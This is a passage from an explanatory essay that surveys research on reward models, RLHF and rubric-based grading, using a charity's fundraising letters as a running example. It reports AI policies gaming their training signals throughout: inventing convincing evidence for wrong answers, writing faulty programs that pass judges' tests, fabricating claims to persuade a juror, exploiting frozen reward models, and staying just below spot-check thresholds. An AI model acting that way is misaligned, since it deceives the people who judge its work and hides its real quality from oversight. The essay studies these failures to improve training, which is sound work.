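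The first half of that answer can be proved. Let *s*(*x*) be a letter's score and *v*(*x*) its true value, and suppose they never differ by more than *ε*. If *A* is the letter with the highest score and *B* is the letter with the highest value, then

*v*(*A*) ≥ *s*(*A*) − *ε* ≥ *s*(*B*) − *ε* ≥ *v*(*B*) − 2*ε*.

If every letter's score is off by at most *ε*, the letter with the highest score is at most 2*ε* worse than the best one, however many letters the AI searches. A rule that is accurate on only 99 percent of letters has no such guarantee, because its errors on the rest may be any size.

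The first participant offers a counterexample. At 20, he tried to maximize the number of pages he read each day and drifted toward lighter books. Light books were already familiar to him, so this doesn't look like a failure to generalize to unfamiliar cases. It still fits the inequality, because page count greatly overstated the value of light books. Large errors can therefore occur in familiar cases as well as unfamiliar ones.

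That weakens the critics' premise that wrongly approved actions lie mostly at the edge of the rule. The housing letter can lie far from the edge, among dozens of similar letters that the reviewer has approved. An AI that treats precedents as limits also lets the letter through, because her approvals settle the case and leave the AI no reason to ask.

The second participant expects an AI trained on ratings to end up pursuing the ratings themselves. It may understand what people want, but whenever that differs from what they rate highly, pursuing the ratings earns more reward. A powerful AI might then lock the raters into suits that make them press the approval button. The first participant doubts this, because raters would punish any such behavior in training, and the AI might learn not to hurt people before it understood in detail how the ratings worked. He admits that this requires a delicate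 balance, because the AI must generalize from a few forbidden kinds of violence to all of them without concluding that only the ratings matter.

They agree that all-knowing raters would remove most of this problem, and both suggest that it may be enough for raters to know everything the AI knows. This helps show what a reflective ruling would involve in practice. The charity would show the reviewer whatever the AI knew about the missing families before she ruled on the housing letter. But this fails if training has favored such letters because they do well and the AI has never represented what is wrong with them.

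### Training on approval

Human judges make systematic errors that training can amplify. As *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts, Sharma and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Optimizing answers to score well on models of these preferences sometimes made the answers more agreeable and less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering.

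*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on gaining approval without being correct. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the first task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a general one trained on preferences from a public chatbot comparison site and a task-specific one trained on judgments of similar arguments. In the second task, the model wrote programs. To imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

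The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, using 250 questions for each task. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more when they were right. They didn't know whether an output was produced before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
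|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the tests judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, it rose, and the model misled people far less often.

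On the evidential view, this looks like a model learning to exploit *b*. But in the reading task, the "correct" answers also came from people, who worked in groups of three to five with no time limit. A defender of the constitutive view can therefore describe the result as a growing gap between hurried rulings and careful ones, which is still a failure if the careful ruling is the one that counts.

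Later work has weakened the evidence from the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. As a result, the language model usually could not learn to answer correctly and could gain reward only by making its answers sound correct.

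When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they went back to shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened passages do not fully explain the earlier decline. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

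In a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, the original researchers defend withholding the passage from the reward model on the grounds that people with little time can't check long sources either. A reviewer who sees the housing letter but not the records behind it is in a similar position. This argument doesn't justify withholding the passage from the language model, which had no honest way to succeed without it.

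### When changing the judge's mind is the goal

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that rewarded small language models for changing a judge's mind. The models received the evidence and acted as prosecutors in cases based on trials at London's Old Bailey court. A larger model acted as the juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three messages. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in that probability. This reward optimizes for the ruling a judge gives after the AI has influenced the judge.

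When the juror started at 10 percent, one prosecutor raised that probability by 49 points before training and 86 points after. The prosecutor's invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favor them over invention. The best remedies combined instructions on acceptable persuasion, honest examples and penalties for dishonest methods.

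Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether the invented claims were true. Versions from later in training were worse at recognizing that the same claims were false. So giving a reviewer everything the AI knows might not be enough, because training may also have made the AI worse at recognizing what is false.

The juror was an AI model, and people may respond differently. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a study with human participants in which training a model on persuasive examples increased its effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on preferences between answers had no measurable additional effect. The researchers had not registered their plan in advance. Also, a more persuasive model is not necessarily less truthful.

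People are also better at resisting falsehood than a judge who approves every persuasive letter. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant arguing with people who received no feedback persuaded them 81 percent of the time when its answer was true and 48 percent when it was false. When people did receive feedback, they relied on an unhelpful assistant's hints 4 percent of the time, down from 29 percent. In conversations, the unhelpful assistant's success rate fell from 61 to 42 percent, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

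Another way to get better rulings is to ask for them later. *RLHS* (2025) describes training on feedback from people or AI judges who have seen a simulation of an answer's consequences. In tests outside the training domain, its models did better on every measure than models trained on immediate feedback. For the charity, this would mean asking the reviewer to rule on the housing letter after she saw how donors reacted to the full figures. But the simulation is also a proxy, and it would help only if it included the 60 families the charity never reached.

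## Experiments with frozen and updated reward models

Experiments with reward models provide the best measurements of whether new judgments can keep a learned rule accurate while a search optimizes against it. A reward model is an extension rule that gives numerical scores. Researchers train another model, the *policy*, to get high scores, and they can compare the results of freezing the reward model during this training with the results of updating it.

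### From comparisons to scores

The people who supply the judgments usually see two outputs and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))].

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one leads by 1, its chance is 73 percent, and if it leads by 3, its chance is 95 percent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

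Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the charity's reviewer prefers letter A and the model gave that choice a probability of 73 percent, the loss is 0.31. If the model gave it 27 percent, the loss is 1.31, and training raises A's score relative to B's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so that one careless choice could not force the scores to an extreme.

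Training on comparisons can produce a bad rule, just as training on rulings can. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

A comparison contains less information than a ruling. The reviewer forbade both the invented story and the false deadline. If she had only compared them, the AI would have learned which one she disliked less, but not that both were unacceptable. The formula also captures only relative preference, because adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A reward model's scores therefore don't show where a letter becomes acceptable, and anyone using the model as a filter has to set the threshold by other means.

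Comparisons also leave out how much better one output is than the other. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. A comparison also comes without a reason, so it ranks two letters but not the considerations behind them, whereas a ruling in Horty's reason model does rank the considerations.

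Researchers accept these losses because comparisons are quick and fairly reliable. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that labelers can make 750 comparisons an hour. If a ruling with reasons provides more information than a comparison, experiments on reward models may understate how well a precedent base could work. They may also overstate the danger for a system that uses its rule only as a filter, because the policies in these experiments are trained to maximize the score.

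### Feedback only at the start

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. While the agent practiced, people compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the researchers kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. They trained three reward models and chose clips on which the three disagreed, although random clips worked better on some tasks. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which were collected in under an hour.

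The researchers then collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, using a program with access to the true score in place of people. The agents did poorly. In Pong, a video version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same sequence of moves in extremely long volleys.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent meets change as it learns, so the early comparisons captured only part of the true reward. They conclude that people need to give feedback throughout training. But the early clips came from an agent that had hardly begun to learn, so the result is weak evidence about a mature precedent base.

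### Freezing a reward model that had worked

Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models that had already received plenty of feedback. They trained agents on nine Atari games, starting from recordings of an expert player. The agents then played for 50 million steps with up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 before the main training and the rest during it. They updated the reward model every 100,000 steps. In most runs, a program that knew the game score again made the comparisons.

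For each game, the researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, although having a reward model with the benefit of all the feedback from the start should have made the game easier to learn. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed.

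This is *reward hacking*, gaining score by exploiting errors or gaps in the scoring instead of doing what people wanted. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. With continuing feedback, the game score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when many labels were wrong, but the drop was temporary. Once an agent used an exploit often, the exploit appeared in the clips and received poor labels.

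Defenders of precedents can point out that the same method worked when feedback continued and failed in three games when it stopped. Critics can answer that even after thousands of comparisons, the reward model was not safe to use without further feedback. It had worked for one agent because the feedback covered that agent's behavior as it changed, but a new agent's behavior exposed errors that the feedback had not corrected.

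Some failures also occurred with continuing feedback. The table includes the Pong result from Christiano and colleagues.

| Game | Feedback | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Simulated, only at the start | The agent avoided losing points but did not win any |
| Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Simulated, then frozen | The agent found loopholes that raised its predicted reward and ruined its score |
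| Montezuma's Revenge | Continuing, from people | People marked down deaths, which the game does not penalize, and the agent became passive |
| Pong, Breakout | Continuing, from people | People cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart |
| Seaquest | Continuing, simulated | The agent never learned to surface, because extra time shooting enemies outweighed a small penalty for the end of the game |

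Ibarz and colleagues use videos to show the loopholes in the three games with frozen reward models, and give only a general explanation in writing. The reward models tracked the true score less closely over short stretches of play than over long ones, and an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time.

In the rows with human feedback, the people who gave the feedback wanted something different from the game score. As with the housing letter, more judgments from the same people would not have helped. A defender of the constitutive view could reply that the proper standard was these people's preferences, not the game score, but they presumably did not want the agent to drop the ball on purpose.

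Human error contributed too. People mislabeled 5 to 10 percent of the comparisons, which made little difference in most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Four rounds of new judgments

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the periodic retraining whose effect Gao and colleagues had only calculated. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges as the gold standard.

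Each round had five steps.

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold standard picked the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model on these comparisons, in some versions together with comparisons from earlier rounds.
4. They chose a starting policy, which could be the original model, the latest policy or a blend of the two.
5. They optimized that policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps, with a small penalty for moving away from its starting point.

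The experiments ran for four rounds, with most versions repeated eight times using different random seeds. In tests of different ways to use the judgments, the policy restarted from the original model in every round. Pooling all past comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The alternatives were using only the latest comparisons, using a sample from every round, and averaging the reward models from different rounds.

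The first-round policy, which was trained against only one reward model, collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200, and its gold score became negative. In the fourth round, every version that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high divergences. For comparison, choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 10, so these policies had moved very far from the original.

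By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had learned from 4,000 comparisons, while the first-round model had learned from only 1,000. More data reduces over-optimization even without updating, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data. But the version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so judgments on the current policy's answers helped even when the number of comparisons stayed the same. Wolf and colleagues did not train the first reward model on 4,000 comparisons at once, which would have shown how much of pooling's advantage came from spreading them over several rounds.

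For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. The researchers also compared the whole distribution of each reward model's scores with the gold standard's, since averages can hide large errors on a few answers. In every round, the two distributions moved further apart once the policy had left the range of answers the reward model had learned from, and they did so fastest in the first round. New judgments improved the reward model on the kinds of answers earlier policies had produced, but further optimization still took the policy beyond that range.

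### Whether the rounds settle down

Repeated correction might eventually produce a stable reward model. Wolf and colleagues, borrowing from the theory of *performative prediction*, call a reward model stable if training a policy on it, judging that policy's answers and retraining the reward model on those judgments leaves it unchanged. A stable reward model would already give the right score to any exploit the policy found.

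The theory guarantees that repeated retraining converges on one stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. For example, if every change in the reward model leads to a change half as large in the next round, an initial change of size 1 is followed by changes of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the process settles. If each change leads to one at least as large, the process may never settle.

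Reinforcement learning often doesn't meet this condition, because a small change in the scores can make a very different answer the best one. In the charity example, a slightly lower score for success stories could make the AI switch entirely to letters for the bereaved. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the rounds converge, though they still might.

Defenders can call the four rounds a clear success, even if the rule didn't become perfect, because a rule updated with new judgments held up under a search that made a frozen one fail. Critics can point out that some over-optimization remained, and that in each round the judges saw a policy's answers only after it had trained against the previous reward model. Bad answers do no harm in a simulation, but a fundraising AI might send bad letters before anyone judges them.

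Correction was also easier in one respect than it would be with human reviewers, who can misjudge quality. The researchers defined quality by the gold standard's judgments, so those judgments were right by definition. The experiment ran for only four rounds, so the results can't show whether the remaining over-optimization would eventually disappear or level off.

### When the policy does not recover

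The policies compared so far began each round from the original model. Wolf and colleagues also tried carrying the latest policy into the next round, which saves training it again. These policies often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization. When the researchers carried the whole policy over, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. When they sampled past comparisons in the same way but restarted the policy each time, the results improved with every round.

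They attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that the policy already produces. If one in 10 drafts of a fundraising letter is honest, training has plenty of good examples to reward. But if only one in 10 million is honest, one will almost never turn up in training, even if the new reward model would give it the highest score.

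Correcting the rule therefore doesn't by itself correct a policy already trained on it. The comparison between carried-over and restarted policies is imperfect, because each version's reward models learned from its own policy's answers. An over-optimized policy may have produced less useful pairs to judge, but whatever the reason, new judgments did not undo the damage.

Christiano and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem in Atari games by training the reward model on early comparisons before the agent began learning from it. They did this to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy".

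Blending the latest policy with its starting point worked better. Average results improved steadily, particularly with the larger reward model, but the runs with the worst over-optimization did not recover. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable method, but it discards whatever useful behavior the policy learned in earlier rounds.

The Case Law Grounding system looks up past cases each time it makes a decision, so a new ruling can affect its next verdict. If the charity instead trains its AI on the extension rule, the AI may keep writing misleading success stories even after the rule has been updated to reject them. The charity may then have to return to an older version of the AI as well as update the rule.

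### Retraining at a larger scale

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested reward-model retraining with a much larger policy, a 35-billion-parameter model trained to write replies in counseling conversations. The reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The researchers measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark for mental health conversations.

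When the reward model was frozen, the scores it gave kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. About 60 percent of replies eventually began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. In a second task, with a reward model for short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counseling reward model. Language models had already identified 20 patterns that the policy appeared to exploit. The researchers paired replies that showed at least one of these patterns with better-scoring replies to the same prompt that showed none. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model.

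The policy exploited the new reward model too. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, and most of the exploits were different from the earlier ones. This closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, even though the researchers gave thousands of examples rather than just a list of bans. The reward model's test accuracy had barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, so the researchers could not tell from it how the repair would hold up under optimization.

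Still, this was only one round of retraining, and Wolf and colleagues also found over-optimization after their early rounds. No psychologist judged the new pairs. For the good examples, the researchers used replies that the old reward model had scored in its top quarter, so the new model could have inherited errors that were not on the list. The change in exploits suggests that the retraining corrected many of the old ones. The result is stronger evidence against relying on a single repair than against continuing human judgment.

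Updating can also reduce gains in quality. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), repeated rounds with new judgments from GPT-4.1 limited the growth of a bias but also reduced the improvement in the policy's win rate.

### Spot checks during training

A frozen reward model doesn't always cause a collapse. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against frozen reward models and measured quality with two larger ones. They calculated the share of the apparent improvement that the larger models did not confirm:

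1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score).

If the proxy score rises by 1 and the gold score by 0.4, the share of the proxy gain not matched by the gold score is 0.6. At the end of training this share ranged from 0.41 to 0.66, but the gold score mostly leveled off instead of falling. Wang and colleagues attribute the leveling off to the penalty that limited how far the policies could move from the starting model. Such a limit can thus prevent some of the damage even without new judgments, although much of the later training was wasted.

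Different reward models led to different exploits, even though they had learned from the same pool of comparisons and the researchers had matched their accuracy. Policies trained on a Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests. Those trained on a Llama reward model left 67 to 98 percent of factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. As with the "Freedom" and "Love" reward models, the starting model helped determine which rule training produced, and here both rules rewarded behavior that most people would consider a fault.

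The researchers also tried spot checks, in which the gold score replaced the proxy score for some answers and the policy received a penalty if the proxy score had been too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so the penalty was ten times as large with a 2 percent chance of a check as with a 20 percent chance. Rare checks with large penalties barely helped, but moving from 2 to 20 percent, with the smaller penalty, raised the policy's win rate by about 4 points.

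For the charity, this favors checking many letters over severely punishing a few violations. But the gold standard scored every checked answer accurately, which the charity's reviewer can't do for the housing letter unless she knows about the missing families. When the researchers targeted suspicious answers instead of checking at random, there was also an early sign that policies learned to stay just below the threshold.

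### Predicting what a correction will do

If designers could predict how a policy will respond to a correction, they could catch a bad one before training on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, a follow-up by much the same team, tested a simple formula for this. The change in how often a feature appears should be roughly proportional to

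Cov(*f*, Δ*r*),

where *f* is the amount of the feature in an answer, Δ*r* is the change in the answer's score, and Cov is their covariance across answers to the same prompt. A feature becomes more common if answers that contain it gain more from the correction, or lose less, than other answers do.

Suppose the charity's AI writes four kinds of letter equally often. Two kinds have a false deadline and no sad story, and the other two have a sad story and no deadline. A ruling lowers the score of letters with false deadlines by 1. The covariance between sad stories and the change in score is +0.25, so sad stories become more common, although nobody has ruled on them. If those stories are also misleading, the correction has replaced one exploit with another.

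Wang and colleagues tested the formula on six policies already trained against a frozen reward model. They made eight versions of the reward model that placed more or less value on features such as headings, lists and closing summaries, then continued training for 200 steps. Two edits that lowered the value of headings and raised the value of summaries made answers far too long, with 48 and 30 percent of them reaching the length limit. For the other six edits, the formula correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast.

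Predicting whether an edit would improve the policy was harder. Over the first 30 steps, the formula ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores. By step 200, the ranking of the constructed edits had reversed, but three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order. A charity that judged a correction by the first few letters that followed could therefore choose the wrong correction.

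## Experiments with fixed and evolving grading criteria

Reward models give scores without reasons. Developers now also train language models against *rubrics*, lists of written criteria, usually weighted, that another language model uses to grade each answer. A criterion resembles a ruling with its reason attached. When the charity's reviewer forbids a letter because of its false deadline, the charity can add "gives a false deadline" to its rubric and check every later letter against that criterion.

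People can read a rubric and see what it rewards, which they can't do with a reward model. But a judge, usually a language model, still has to decide whether a new letter meets each criterion, and the rubric omits whatever nobody thought to write down. The extension rule here is the rubric and the judge together, and either can be wrong.

### How a rubric scores a letter

Each criterion has a weight *w*, which is positive for a feature that an answer should have and negative for one it shouldn't. The judge sets *g* to 1 if the answer has the feature and to 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the score as

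*R* = [Σ⁺ *w g* + Σ⁻ |*w*| (1 − *g*)] / Σ |*w*|,

where Σ⁺ adds up the criteria with positive weights, Σ⁻ adds up those with negative weights, and Σ covers all of them. An answer earns points for each good feature it has and each bad feature it avoids. The table applies a rubric with three criteria to three fundraising letters.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
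| Explains what a donation pays for | +5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tells a client's story | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a false deadline | −4 | No | Yes | No |
| Score | | 12/12 = 1.00 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

The reviewer forbade false deadlines outright, yet letter B beats the honest letter C because B's merits outweigh its fault. C would win only if the penalty were larger than 5. A ruling that only allows or forbids a letter doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

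In most rubric experiments, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and training strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. If the AI had written only letters B and C, training would have strengthened the one with the false deadline. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group.

### A weak judge and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how policies exploit fixed rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

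A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 5, the rate is 50 percent.

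| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rate could rise without the answers getting worse if real improvements ran out while the judge kept making its usual mistakes. But with the weak judge, scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. They did not decline with the strong judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in exploitation under the weak judge. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and the panel consists of language models, which may miss the same flaws as the judges.

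Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with a newer Qwen model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard. On medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72 percent, while the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent and then declined. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak. Several of the researchers also work at Scale AI, and they used the same weak judge and collection of rubrics, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

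Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write answers when given the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, although the training judge's score was still rising. A developer could use this sign to decide when to stop training or ask for new judgments, but it can't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

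### Misapplying a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 errors in which a judge credited an answer with meeting a criterion that it didn't meet. In 36 percent of them, the answer met only part of the criterion. For example, a letter might be required to say what a donation pays for and how much that costs, but give only the purpose. In 35 percent, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. In the remaining 29 percent, the judge accepted something related to the topic but not specific enough. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

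In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how much a judge's credit depends on the content it is supposed to reward. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. In one example, the criterion required an answer to ask where a patient lived, but the judge credited an answer that only said that medical guidelines vary by region.

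A policy can exploit this by writing sentences that sound relevant but contain no specific claims. If the charity's judge accepts "your gift makes a real difference" as an explanation of what a donation pays for, the AI has no reason to give a real explanation. A better judge or a more precise criterion can correct this without any new decision about what the charity wants.

### Lacking a criterion

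A rubric can also fail when the judge applies every criterion correctly. The misleading housing letter, which reports only on families the charity could reach, would score 1.00 if it told a client's story and explained what donations pay for. None of the three criteria concerns the families missing from its figures.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this failure in the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

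The result depends partly on the instructions given to the judges without the rubric. They were told to count false claims and to rank a short accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. Most people would probably want medical advice judged the same way. Training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating more than twice as much as training with the strong one, so the judge's accuracy still mattered.

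The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. In a sample covering 500 prompts, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent depended on whether claims were correct or whether the answer avoided a fault. During training, the share of criteria for including things that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. The researchers did not train on rebalanced rubrics, so they have not proved that the imbalance caused the decline.

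Physicians' rubrics are also lopsided, with 76 percent of the weight in HealthBench rewarding what an answer contains. Listing the facts a good answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways a bad one can mislead. The nearest unblocked strategy works because of the same difficulty. Improving the judge will not remove it, so someone has to notice the fault and add a criterion.

### Adding criteria during training

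In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a language model add the missing criteria. Their method, OnlineRubrics, revises the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from either the original model or the policy one step earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences that the human-written rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. About eight remain after it merges duplicates. The method then scores the same answers with the new criteria included, before the policy learns from them.

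The paper motivates this with a bound on the error in each training update. The error is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding true criteria lowers the bound. However, the proof assumes that people's real standard is a weighted list and that the judge applies every criterion correctly. It therefore covers missing criteria, but not misapplied criteria or criteria that o3-mini adds and people would reject.

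The main baseline was the same human-written rubrics, left unchanged. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model, the fixed rubrics produced a win rate of 46.4 percent. The two versions of OnlineRubrics reached 54.0 and 55.0 percent. Adding a fixed list of general requirements to every rubric gave 44.4 percent.

When o3-mini wrote extra criteria after seeing a single answer from the original model, the win rate was 48.1 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from criteria based on pairs that included the policy's current behavior, as defenders of updating would expect. The experiment doesn't show whether the pairing or the current behavior mattered more.

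Longer answers account for some of these gains. After a correction for length, the fixed rubrics gave a win rate of 28.0 percent, no better than the untrained model's 28.2, and OnlineRubrics reached 30.4 and 31.5. These are task scores, and Rezaei and colleagues did not measure how often the policy gained credit it didn't deserve. A policy could also improve its win rate with tricks that AlpacaEval's judge rewards.

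*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) applied a similar idea to a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. The criteria are again revised at every step. GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to a question, along with the sources the policy found, and writes criteria for both strengths and faults. One fault was copying text word for word from sources to make the citations look accurate. The initial criteria, which a model wrote after its own web search, remain in use throughout.

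To keep the rubric short, the system keeps the new criteria whose scores vary most across the current answers and discards any that give every answer the same score. This makes training efficient, since the policy learns nothing from a criterion that all answers meet or all answers fail. But the system also discards a criterion when every answer has the fault it checks for. If all the charity's drafts left out the 60 missing families, a criterion about those families would give every draft the same score, and the system would drop it.

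Shao and colleagues compared this with training on the initial criteria alone. Without the evolving criteria, the average task score was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew during training. They also note that a higher reward in training did not always mean better results on the benchmarks.

Some of the benefit may come from changing the target rather than from the content of the new criteria. *Rubric Dropout* added no criteria but ignored a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric at every step, so that no criterion was a constant target. On science questions, the largest model's gold score fell from its peak by 18.0 points with 30 percent ignored and 16.4 points with 50 percent ignored, compared with 21.5 points with the full fixed rubric. The random changes slowed the reward hacking but did not stop it. Neither OnlineRubrics nor DR Tulu tested a random change like this for comparison.

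### Training the model that writes the criteria

In *EvoRubrics*, published in June 2026, Ding, Huang and colleagues trained the policy together with a rubric writer, the model that writes the grading criteria. They built both from the same Qwen model, with a separate set of added weights for each. At every step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a third model scores every answer against every rubric. The policy's reward is its average score. The rubric writer earns a reward for criteria that distinguish between the answers, cover different topics, resemble the human-made rubric and help the policy improve its answers.

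The researchers compared it with training on HealthBench's own fixed rubrics and with OnlineRubrics. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The HealthBench column shows the share of available points earned on hard medical cases, and the FollowBench column how often an answer satisfied every constraint in a set of general instructions.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | FollowBench |
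|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.5% | 47.8% |
| Fixed human-made rubrics | 27.8% | 32.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 8.0% | 23.7% |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics without human-made rubrics | 34.0% | 34.5% |

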